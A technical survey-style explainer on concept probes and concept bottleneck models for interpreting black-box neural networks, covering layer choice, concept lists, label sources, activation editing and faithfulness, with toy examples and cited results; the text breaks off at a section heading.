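# Concept probes for black-box networks: reading hidden features as language concepts, editing them, and testing whether the reading is faithful

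## What a concept probe is and what it can be used for

A concept probe is a small function that estimates, from the internal numbers of a trained neural network, whether a named property is present in the input. Researchers call this property a concept. If the network classifies animal photographs, chest X-rays or product reviews, the concept might be "striped", "fluid in the lungs" or "sarcastic". Between taking in pixels and producing a class, an image classifier computes long lists of unlabeled numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them, which is why such a network is called a black box. The probe converts those numbers into a score for each concept. Training the probe does not change the network.

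Probing has roots in research on language. In 2015 researchers began to train classifiers on word representations to find out which grammatical properties the classifiers could recover (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear classifier probe as a tool for studying a network's intermediate layers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) then let users define their own concepts, such as "curly" or "striped", by collecting example images. Papers still differ in what they call "probing". *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reserves the word for classifiers that choose among several labels, while *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to the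 method of Kim and colleagues. The broader sense is more convenient, since the mathematics hardly differs.

### One network, two parts

To attach a probe, we first choose a layer and split the network there into two functions. The first function, $h$, includes everything up to and including that layer. It maps the input $x$ to a vector $z = h(x)$, called the activation or the hidden features. The second function, $g$, is the rest of the network, called the original head. It maps the activation to the prediction $\hat{y} = g(z)$. Running $h$ and then $g$ reproduces the network exactly, so the split is only a way of describing the network and changes no weights.

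The probe is a separate function, $q$, that also takes the activation $z$. For each network input, it outputs a concept score for each concept. The network computes its prediction by applying $g$ to $z$, without using these scores. For example, a probe may give a score for fluid in a patient's lungs, but the network doesn't use that score to compute its diagnosis.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) illustrate their method in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* with a grizzly bear that a network mistakes for an otter. In a toy version with invented numbers, suppose the bear is standing in a river and the activation for this photo is $z = (1, 2)$. A real activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers.

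The original head and the probe both first compute a logit, which can be any real number. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of an answer, so zero means even odds, a positive value favours the answer, and a negative value counts against it. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, turns a logit $t$ into a number between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at $t = 0$, 0.73 at $t = 1$ and 0.95 at $t = 3$.

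| Output | Formula for the logit | Logit at $z = (1, 2)$ | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head: grizzly rather than otter | $2z_1 - z_2 - 0.5$ | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Probe: "muscular body" | $z_1 - 1.5$ | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Probe: "water" | $-0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2$ | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The probability of grizzly is 0.38, so the network answers otter. (The "muscular body" score is also 0.38, but this is a coincidence because the formulas are different.) The "water" score is right for this photo and the "muscular body" score is too low. These scores are consistent with the network answering otter because it detected the river but not the bear's build. They don't establish that explanation, because the scores come from $q$ and the answer comes from $g$.

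Each probe formula also defines a direction in activation space, the one along which the concept's logit rises fastest. This direction is $(1, 0)$ for "muscular body" and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ for "water". Kim and colleagues call such a direction a concept activation vector. They find it by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of examples with the concept from those of other examples.

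### Building the concepts in from the start

An older approach forces the network to use concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, then derives its answer from those predictions alone. Such systems for recognising faces and animals existed by 2009, but networks that predicted the answer directly from the image soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design for modern deep networks.

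One of their two test cases was grading knee arthritis. The model estimates ten clinical variables from an X-ray, including how narrow the joint space is and whether there are bone spurs, and then computes the severity using only those estimates. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can therefore overwrite that value, and the model recomputes the severity.

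To build such a model, Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have exactly one neuron per concept, and added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between each neuron's output and the true value of its concept. This term requires concept labels during training. Without them, the third neuron might learn some other pattern that helps with grading instead of bone spurs. The knee data held 36,369 examples with ten clinical variables each, and the other test case used 11,788 bird photographs with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. After training, the model needs only the image.

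The results were good enough to revive interest in the approach. When grading knee X-rays for severity on a scale from 0 to 3, the best bottleneck models had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the bird photos, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Those corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the reduction indicates what accurate corrections can achieve, but not how well a doctor would do.

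Concept bottleneck models have serious drawbacks, though, for anyone who already has a trained network. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) notes that training sets rarely have concept labels, that bottleneck models are often less accurate than unrestricted networks, and that overwriting a concept corrects one prediction without changing the model. Kim and colleagues had earlier argued, more generally, that switching to an interpretable model may be burdensome for users whose existing network performs well. These drawbacks led to interest in getting the same benefits from networks already trained without concepts in mind.

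Mathematically the step is short. As *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) points out, a simple concept bottleneck layer and a sparse linear probe can compute the same formula,

$$c_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_d W_{kd}\, z_d\Big),$$

in which the score for concept $k$ is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The difference lies in the training. In a bottleneck model the concept labels are part of the loss from the beginning. A probe starts from whatever activations the network already has, and its makers supply the concept labels afterwards.

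### Reading, rebuilding, editing

The simplest use of a probe is to read the activation. For the bear photo, it gives a short description in words (water likely, muscular body unlikely) that a person can check against the picture. Kim and colleagues went further and measured how strongly a prediction such as "zebra" responds to the direction for "striped". They also applied this method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and it helped to show where the model diverged from a medical expert's knowledge. Reading a network this way does not require retraining or changing it.

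A probe can also supply the input for a new classifier. Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze the network up to the chosen layer, attach a probe to that layer, and train a concept head, a classifier that receives only the concept scores. The head is usually linear and sparse, so only a few concepts count towards each class and a person can inspect their weights. The frozen layers, probe and head together form a post-hoc concept bottleneck. In the bear example, we would replace $2z_1 - z_2 - 0.5$ with a newly learned formula whose only inputs are the two concept scores, which are 0.38 and 0.73 for this photo.

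That makes it a new model, with its own answers and errors. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% when the answer had to be computed from 170 concepts. For skin lesions, even with eight concepts, the score fell only slightly, from 0.963 to 0.947, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, warn against confusing concept bottleneck models, which are meant to replace a black box, with methods that explain one.

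Editing changes the input to the original head but leaves the head itself unchanged. In the procedure of Laguna and colleagues, the user specifies the correct concept values, and a search finds a new activation $z'$ that is close to $z$ and for which the probe's output agrees with those values. The original head then computes a new prediction from $z'$. Their intended use is for cases such as a doctor marking the findings on a chest X-ray so that the classifier takes them into account. In the bear example, the user would raise the value of "muscular body" and check whether $2z_1 - z_2 - 0.5$ is above zero at $z'$.

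A concept probe leaves every weight of the original model unchanged. A hospital that had thoroughly tested a classifier could therefore keep using it with a probe, whereas a new concept head would require new tests. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Intervening in Black Box* that each edit affects only one input and doesn't correct the network's parameters, and that training the probe takes additional data.

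### Finding a concept is not the same as controlling it

Koh and colleagues doubted probes after comparing them with their bottleneck models in 2020. They trained linear probes on ordinary networks for the knee and bird tasks. The probes got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, against 3% for the bottlenecks, and their typical error on the knee variables was 0.68, against 0.53. These results are for particular networks, and a better network or a more flexible probe might narrow the gap.

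They also objected that even if some combination of neurons predicts a concept perfectly, it is unclear how to modify the activation to change only that concept. Without that ability, they argued, one can say that a model registers a narrow joint space but can hardly test whether this affects its prediction.

The bear example shows the difficulty. Suppose the user wants to raise the "muscular body" logit by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5. Adding 1 to $z_1$ does this, but it also lowers the "water" logit by 0.6, although the river is still in the picture. Adding 1 to $z_1$ and 0.75 to $z_2$ also works, and it leaves "water" unchanged. In the original head, the probability of grizzly rises to 0.82 after the first edit and to 0.68 after the second. The "muscular body" formula can't determine which edit to use, because both raise the logit by the same amount. The user could require "water" to stay fixed,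 but a concept that nobody probed for, such as fur colour, may still shift unnoticed.

Later measurements suggest that the worry was justified. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, set two requirements for an edit. It should be complete, so that the activation fully encodes the new value of the target property, and selective, so that other properties don't change. They tested six editing methods on BERT, an older language model, using the task of matching a verb to a singular or plural subject. All six methods traded completeness against selectivity, and none achieved both. The test was narrow, covering one model and one point of grammar, but it was also close to the easiest case, since it involved only two properties with two values each.

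The objection also applies to bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues offered as the remedy. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that the training loss requires each component of the bottleneck to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not keep other information out. In the worst case, a single component could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss. Overwriting it would then alter much more than one concept. Koh and colleagues had seen a symptom of poor alignment in a knee model whose training put too much weight on the final grade and too little on the concepts. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones made its error slightly worse. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, found that bottleneck models with high accuracy on both concepts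 and task can still pass extra information about the answer through their concept scores, or base a score on the wrong part of the image.

Both designs therefore isolate a concept only to some degree. A bottleneck model has a designated place for each concept, but someone using a probe has to choose which of many possible changes to the activation counts as changing the concept.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

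Researchers commonly ask whether a concept-based explanation is faithful, and they use the word for three different questions.

- *Semantic faithfulness*: do the concept scores track the concepts whose names they bear, on the data at hand?
- *Fidelity*: does the concept bottleneck give the same outputs as the original network?
- *Causal use*: does the original network's prediction depend on the concept information that the probe reads?

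Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, use "faithfulness" in the semantic sense. They call a probe faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concept labels on inputs from the actual task, and they don't accept a good score on other images as a substitute. Kumar and Ahuja use the word to mean fidelity. They call an explanation completely faithful if a simpler stand-in model can reproduce the network's output from it for every input. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also treats comparing a stand-in's outputs with those of the black box as a test of fidelity. Belinkov is concerned with causal use, and points out that a probe can find a correlation between activations and a property even when the network doesn't use that property in its predictions. Sharkey and colleagues conclude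 that probes should serve only to generate hypotheses, which then need to be tested by intervention or some other method.

A method can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Fidelity, for instance, is agreement with the network even when the network is wrong, so a concept head with perfect fidelity would repeat the network's mistake of calling the bear an otter. Perfect fidelity also doesn't guarantee that the concepts mean anything. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a classifier can recover the original network's predictions exactly from the scores of a random projection.

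Semantic faithfulness does not imply causal use. If the bear network is given a different head, with the logit $0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2 - 2$, its activations don't change, so the "water" probe is exactly as accurate as before. But a step along the "water" direction, $(-0.6, 0.8)$, changes the new head's logit by $0.8 \times (-0.6) + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$, so moving the activation any distance that way leaves the prediction the same. With the original head, $2z_1 - z_2 - 0.5$, a step of length 1 in that direction lowers the grizzly logit by 2.

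## Choosing the layer to probe and the list of concepts

Anyone who builds a probe has to choose which layer it reads and which concepts it scores. Training can't make up for a bad choice of either, because a probe can't recover a concept that the layer has lost or score one that isn't on its list.

### The layer

Researchers often attach probes to the last hidden layer, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues do. The original head is then linear, meaning each class's logit is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. This makes edits easy to follow. With the bear network's head, $2z_1 - z_2 - 0.5$, raising $z_1$ by 1 adds 2 to the grizzly logit on every photo. If the probes were attached one layer earlier, the head might include a step such as $\max(0, z_1 - 2)$, a kind of operation many networks apply between layers. Raising $z_1$ from 1 to 2 would then change nothing, but raising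 it from 2 to 3 would, so the effect of an edit would depend on the photo.

The network may already have discarded the concept by the last layer. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes a similar loss in neural decoding, which uses brain activity to identify the image a person is viewing. With features from deeper layers of the vision network, the retrieved images more often belonged to the right broad category, such as animals or food. But the share of exact matches peaked at an intermediate layer and fell sharply at the last one, which the paper attributes to lost texture detail. The experiment did not involve concept probes, but a probe for "striped" could be less accurate at the last layer for the same reason.

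Some simple concepts remain in late layers. *FaCT* (2025) found mostly simple concepts in an early layer of an image classifier, such as red dots, curves and tiles, and a mixture of simple and complex ones in a late layer, including red surfaces, baby faces and ping-pong balls. In one of their image experiments, Laguna and colleagues probe and edit the second layer after a standard image network rather than the last layer.

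The practical way to choose a layer is to train the same kind of probe at several layers and compare their accuracy. The builder splits the labelled examples into three parts, trains one probe per layer on the first, and picks the layer whose probe is most accurate on the second. The builder then reports that probe's accuracy on the third part, which was not used to train the probes or choose the layer.

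In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared layers of several language models in this way. For the concept "ambition", they had GPT-4o write 11,854 short texts, half of them expressing ambition. They used 70% of the texts for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The probe read the activation at the end of each text. Its test accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, was as follows.

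| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 81% | 91% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | 84% | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (24 layers) | 69% | 89% | 89% |

Accuracy rises early and then levels off, so someone who wanted a linear head would lose almost nothing here by probing the last layer.

But high accuracy doesn't prove that the network has computed the concept by that layer. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the word vectors that enter Llama's first layer, before the model has combined any words, and a probe still reached 87%, so word choice alone was enough to predict most of the labels. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) warns that the best-scoring layer may be the one where the example sentences differ most in surface form. It proposes following the concept's direction from layer to layer and probing where the direction settles.

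The best layer also varies between concepts. In a version of Llama that handles images, *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) found that the best layer for detecting a concept in a picture was most often 78–90% of the way through the network. The best layers for concepts in text were more spread out, and some were much earlier. Using one layer for a whole list is therefore a compromise, and it makes sense to check the results for the weakest concepts as well as the average result.

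### Lists from experts and annotated datasets

The most direct source of concepts is the vocabulary that specialists already use. For birds, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the same 112 attributes from the CUB dataset as Koh and colleagues. For skin lesions, they used eight signs that dermatologists look for, taken from the Derm7pt dataset. Such terms have agreed meanings and labelled images, and a doctor can check whether the model uses them sensibly. In the skin model, blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks counted towards malignancy, in line with medical knowledge.

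However, annotation is expensive, and the list may not cover everything the task needs. Using the eight skin signs reduced accuracy only slightly on one collection of images, as the previous section described. On another, ISIC, the score fell from 0.821 to 0.736 on the same scale. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both results as matching the original model, which seems too generous for ISIC. Annotated datasets also don't always contain expert judgments. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that a single non-expert labelled each CUB attribute, and that some distinctions, such as a red belly versus a rufous one, are subjective.

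If no concept list exists for the task, a general one may work. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts from Broden, a collection of annotated images. These concepts include objects (dog), settings (snow), textures (stripes) and image qualities (blurriness).

### Lists from ConceptNet and language models

Generating concepts from class names takes less work. ConceptNet is a public database of everyday facts, stored as relations between words. For each class, Yuksekgonul and colleagues collected everything ConceptNet linked to it by one of five relations: *has a*, *is a*, *part of*, *has property* and *made of*. For example, "cat" yields whiskers, four legs and sharp claws. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 gave 527 concepts. Most of these concepts have no labelled images, so another model has to supply the labels. This is usually CLIP, which was trained on captioned images to measure how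 well a text matches an image.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the language model GPT-3 to generate concepts instead. Their three prompts asked for the most important features for recognising a class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each prompt twice, pooled the answers and applied five filters. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, the filters cut the list from 177 concepts to 142. Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way.

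| Reason for removal | Cut-off | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | Over 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too close to a class name | Similarity above 0.85 | "a cat", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Too close to another concept | Similarity above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Apparently absent from the training images | CLIP score below 0.25 on the five best matches | "a mechanic", "long legs" | 147 |
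| Probe scores don't track CLIP's scores | Similarity below 0.45 | "a bed", "a wheel" | 142 |

The filters barely affect accuracy, which was 86.3% with all of them and 86.6% with none, but they make the explanations more useful. Without them, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". However, the last two filters depend on what CLIP and the probe can detect in small, blurry pictures. They removed "long legs" and "a wheel" even though the dataset is full of horses, deer and cars.

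Oikarinen and colleagues also ran the same procedure on concepts from ConceptNet. The source made little difference for the common objects in CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 65.1% with the GPT-3 list and 63.6% with the ConceptNet list. On the 200 bird species of CUB, accuracy was 74.3% with the GPT-3 list but 2.2% with the ConceptNet list, because ConceptNet has no useful concepts for a name like "Groove-billed Ani".

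A language model is a weak source in its own way, because it writes about the class in general without seeing the images or the network. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that the lists included properties no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch", and things missing from the data, such as "medical report". The lists are also somewhat arbitrary. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated their ImageNet list a second time, accuracy barely changed (71.9% against 72.0%), but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different.

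### Concepts found in the network's own activations

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, object that all these lists assume the network has learned the concepts on them. Their alternative is to extract recurring patterns from the activations and name them afterwards. Suppose the rows of a matrix $A$ are the activations for many images. Discovery methods look for two smaller or sparser matrices such that

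$$A \approx U C^\top,$$

where each column of $C$ is a direction in activation space, and each row of $U$ states how much of every direction one image contains. Each direction is a candidate concept.

Many factorisations fit equally well, so the methods add constraints that favour readable directions. UCBM, the method of Schrodi and colleagues, allows no negative entries in either matrix, so it can describe an activation only by adding parts together. M-CBM, by De Santis and colleagues, and PCBM-ReD, which Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) introduced in *Concepts from Representations*, use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rebuilds the activation $z$ from a layer of hidden units $u$. In M-CBM its training minimises

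$$\|z - \hat{z}\|^2 + \lambda \|u\|_1,$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the rebuilt activation and the second term penalises the total activity of the hidden units. Only a few units are then active for any image, and ideally each responds to one concept. De Santis and colleagues remove units that are rarely active, as long as this hardly affects the original head's predictions. On ImageNet, the head kept about 97% of its accuracy when it received activations rebuilt from the remaining units, so these units capture most of what the head needs.

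The patterns still need names, which Schrodi and colleagues wrote by hand after looking at the images that activated each concept most. They call this manual naming the main limitation of their approach. For a case study on correcting errors, they named concepts for only ten ImageNet classes. In one example, a picture of an electric ray, the names included "blue dotted ray skin" and "dotted ray skin", and one concept was labeled only with a question mark.

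M-CBM uses GPT-4.1 to name each unit from ten images that strongly activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. Half of the second group are deliberately similar to the first. De Santis and colleagues treat the name as a hypothesis. They have GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images for each concept and train a new probe on those labels, at a total cost of about 16 cents per concept. The final score therefore measures the named concept and may no longer match the original unit. GPT-4.1 also gave some features of moles odd names about skin tone, possibly because of the highlighting.

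In PCBM-ReD, one model describes the most activating images and another condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts. The second model then rates each candidate from 1 to 10 for whether it is visible, helps to tell classes apart and avoids shortcuts such as the background. In Gong and colleagues' bird example, "white bellies" scores 8 and "aquatic environment" scores 3. Selecting concepts this way produces sensible explanations, but it can remove concepts the network relies on. If a network recognises ducks by the water around them, an explanation drawn from a list without water will not show that.

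The methods also differ in how they choose among the named concepts. M-CBM merges concepts with nearly identical names, then uses a sparse concept head to select from those that remain. UCBM learns a threshold for each concept and sets scores below it to zero. On ImageNet, an average of 21 of 3,000 concepts remained active per image, while the label-free bottleneck used 4,238 of 4,521. PCBM-ReD builds its list one concept at a time, adding the concept whose CLIP text vector most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors. It skips any concept that the chosen ones can already reproduce. *AnyBottle* (2026) also selects step by step, but keeps only concepts needed to imitate the original network's behaviour.

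The table compares the accuracy of the three methods with that of the original network and the label-free bottleneck, whose concepts come from a language model.

| Method and dataset | Original network | Discovered concepts | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBM, ImageNet | 80.9% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| UCBM, CUB | 76.7% | 74.6% | 74.4% |
| M-CBM, ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |
| M-CBM, CUB | 76.7% | 73.7% | 58.1% |
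| M-CBM, skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 61.4% |
| PCBM-ReD, CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 70.0% | 65.1% |

Discovering concepts in the network has a small advantage in the UCBM rows and a large one in the M-CBM rows. The M-CBM comparison limits both methods to short explanations, in which about five concepts account for at least 95% of a decision. With so few concepts, those taken from the network give much higher accuracy than those from a language model. None of these figures shows that the concept names are right, since bottlenecks built on random words can also be fairly accurate.

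PCBM-ReD is almost as accurate as the original network, but this is partly because it selects concepts for how well they rebuild the activation. It also needs a network like CLIP, in which text and images share a vector space. However, accuracy dropped when Gong and colleagues used concepts extracted from a different image network, which supports the case for discovery.

### Recognising an inadequate list

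A list of concepts fixed in advance may include some that the network never learned. If the concepts are instead discovered from the network, people may not be able to name some of them. Which risk matters more depends on the purpose. Abdelwahab and colleagues prefer to specify concepts beforehand because discovery gives no control over which concepts turn up, which they consider a serious problem where trust is at stake. A hospital that needs a score for fluid in the lungs can't rely on an autoencoder to find that concept. Discovery is the better starting point for learning what a network has picked up, including things nobody thought to ask about.

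With a fixed list, a probe that scores near chance on held-out examples is one warning sign. De Santis and colleagues measured how well probes predicted their concepts on CUB, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.90 for M-CBM and 0.62 for a variant of VLG-CBM, an earlier method that gets its concepts from a language model. The worst tenth of the VLG-CBM concepts averaged 0.46, no better than chance. Different models labelled the images for the two methods, so poor labels may explain part of the gap.

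Another sign is a concept head that is much less accurate than the original network. CIFAR-100 is the most convenient dataset for this comparison because several groups used the same version of CLIP as the original network.

| Source of concepts | Number of concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70.1% |
| Broden (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | 170 | 52.0% |
| ConceptNet (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | 527 | 60.0% |
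| GPT-3, filtered (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 824 | 65.1% |
| Discovered (Gong and colleagues) | Not given | 70.0% |

(Oikarinen and colleagues quote lower figures for the Broden and ConceptNet bottlenecks, 43.2% and 56.0%. The table uses those in the paper by Yuksekgonul and colleagues.)

Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that the Broden concepts are too coarse to separate 100 classes. In support of this, accuracy rose to 68.0% when they added a second predictor that uses the full activation, so the activation contained useful information that the concept scores lacked.

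Accuracy depends on how concepts are filtered and scored as well as on the list. With ConceptNet concepts, the original method reached 60.0% and the method of Oikarinen and colleagues reached 63.6%. Sparsity also lowers accuracy. A sparse classifier on the raw activations, with no concepts, reached only 58.3%. With the GPT-3 list, removing the sparsity constraint raised accuracy from 65.1% to 67.9%, which closes more than half of the gap to the original network.

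It is therefore worth training a concept head without the sparsity constraint before blaming the list. This test can be too lenient, because with enough concepts a dense head can reconstruct the activation from the scores, whatever the concepts mean. De Santis and colleagues say this becomes a risk when there are roughly half as many concepts as entries in the activation.

The choice of list seems to matter less with a stronger network. When Gong and colleagues switched to a larger version of CLIP, the original network scored 87.5% on CIFAR-100 and PCBM-ReD scored 87.3%. V2C-CBM, a method from 2025, reached 86.4%, and LaBo, an older method that takes its concepts from a language model, reached 86.0%.

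Individual mistakes can show which concepts the list lacks. Oikarinen and colleagues report that their ImageNet model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider because the list had no concept that separates the two. The difference may lie in fine patterns that are hard to put into words. Someone who can name the missing feature can add it to the list, but then has to retrain both the probe and the concept head.

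## Getting concept labels and training the probe

After choosing the layer and the concepts, the builder must find out which activations go with which concept. The builder can collect labelled examples, or use a model that links images with text to replace some or all of the labelling. Researchers have used five main methods.

| Source of the concept information | Human concept labels needed | Networks it works with |
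|---|---|---|
| Labelled images from another dataset | About 50 images with each concept and 50 without | Any |
| A small labelled set from the task | Every concept on every image in the set | Any |
| Text embeddings | None | Those that share a space with a text encoder |
| Text embeddings and a linear map | None | Image networks whose features map well onto CLIP's |
| Labels from another model | None | Any |

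### Labelled images from another dataset

The images that define a concept don't have to come from the task. To build a probe for "water", the builder can take 50 images with water and 50 without from a collection such as Broden, run them through the frozen network and record their activations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then separate the two groups with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. It chooses a vector $c$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

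$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|c\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - t_i(c \cdot z_i + b)\big),$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others. The number $C$ sets the penalty for images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The vector $c$ is perpendicular to the boundary, and it serves as the concept activation vector. The concept score of a new activation is

$$s(z) = \frac{z \cdot c}{\|c\|^2}.$$

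In the bear example, the vector for "water" is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, so the activation $(1, 2)$ scores $-0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0$. The vector for "muscular body" is $(1, 0)$, and its score is also 1.0. But the full probe formulas gave logits of 1.0 for water and −0.5 for the muscular body, because they include the constant $b$, which the score leaves out. A concept head can compensate with its own constant, but a person reading the scores can't treat zero as the line between absent and present.

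This method needs few concept labels. On the bird data, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many concept labels as the post-hoc version to perform about as well.

A probe typically fails by picking up something that tends to accompany the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this with 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset. For "horse", they trained a standard probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 other images without horses that the probe wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second probe to separate these from ordinary images without horses. The second probe's training set therefore contained no horses. Across all 148 objects, the standard probes classified 81% of new images correctly and the second probes 74%, where guessing would give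 50%.

The two directions for the same object were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". The experiment doesn't show how much of the 81% depends on the horse itself, since some of the mistakes probably involved animals that share features with horses, such as fur and four legs. But it shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without being given any examples of its concept.

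Accuracy on the training images is even less informative. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiments, the activations had far more entries than there were training images, and a linear boundary classified every training image correctly for all 148 objects. A bad probe can be detected only on images held back from training. These should include images from the task, because a probe trained on one dataset may not work on another. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, abandoned Broden because probes trained on it did not work well on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

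Even a classifier that separates the examples perfectly may not give the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Suppose a concept adds 1 to $z_1$, and the image's brightness shifts $z_1$ and $z_2$ equally. Computing $z_1 - z_2$ detects the concept best because it cancels the brightness, so the classifier's direction is $(1, -1)$. But the concept changes only $z_1$, so the right direction is $(1, 0)$, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

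Pahde and colleagues proposed this difference of averages in 2025 as the "pattern concept activation vector" and found that it follows the concept more closely when the data are noisy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that if the images with the concept also differ in other ways, the difference of averages mixes those differences with the concept, so the examples should usually all come from one class.

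Matched examples reduce the problem for either method. Abdelwahab and colleagues used pairs of texts for their language-model probes. Both texts in a pair copied the structure of the same book passage, but only one contained the concept. They kept a pair only if a separate labelling step gave its two texts opposite labels.

### A small labelled set from the task

Laguna and colleagues avoid the transfer problem by labelling concepts on a small set of images from the task itself. They train one probe, $q$, for all the concepts together by minimising the total concept loss,

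$$\min_q \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(q(z_i), a_i\big),$$

where $a_i$ is the list of concept labels for image $i$. For concepts that are either present or absent, a standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. If $a_{ik}$ is 1 when image $i$ has concept $k$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathcal{L}\big(q(z_i), a_i\big) = -\sum_k \Big[a_{ik}\log q_k(z_i) + (1 - a_{ik})\log\big(1 - q_k(z_i)\big)\Big].$$

When a concept is present, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the total.

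Sometimes the concept labels already exist. For chest X-rays, Laguna and colleagues used the MIMIC-CXR dataset, whose 14 labels come from radiologists' reports. The network predicted one label, whether there is any finding, and the other 13 served as concepts. The network's original training set doesn't need concept labels.

The main weakness of this approach is that a small labelled set may contain very few examples of a rare concept. If 1% of patients have a fracture, 1,000 labelled X-rays contain about ten fractures for the probe to learn from.

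Labels that apply to a whole class cause a different problem. Laguna and colleagues also used Animals with Attributes 2, a set of animal photographs whose 85 attributes are assigned to species rather than to individual photos. Their probe reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.991 on it. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. A probe could get this nearly perfect score by recognising the species instead of the attribute, for example by identifying zebras without detecting their stripes.

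### Text embeddings as concept vectors

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which place a picture and its caption close to each other in the same space. If the black box is CLIP's image encoder, the text encoder can therefore supply the concept vector directly. For stripes,

$$c_{\text{stripes}} = f_{\text{text}}(\text{"stripes"}),$$

and the score is $z \cdot c / \|c\|^2$ as before. There are no example images and no probe training.

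Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this with support vector machines trained on labelled Broden images. With text vectors, the bottleneck's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.7% to 83.3%, and its average precision on COCO-Stuff, a set of scenes with several objects, rose from 0.741 to 0.755. But the text versions also used different, longer concept lists, so the gain may come from the lists rather than better vectors.

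This method depends on how well CLIP understands the words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that CLIP captures everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns" but is less reliable for specialist ones such as "blue whitish veils", a sign of melanoma. CLIP's text encoder also often ignores negation, so "no snow" may give nearly the same vector as "snow". Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the method doesn't work for a network without a matching text encoder, which rules out most classifiers that hospitals and companies already have.

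### A linear map into CLIP's space

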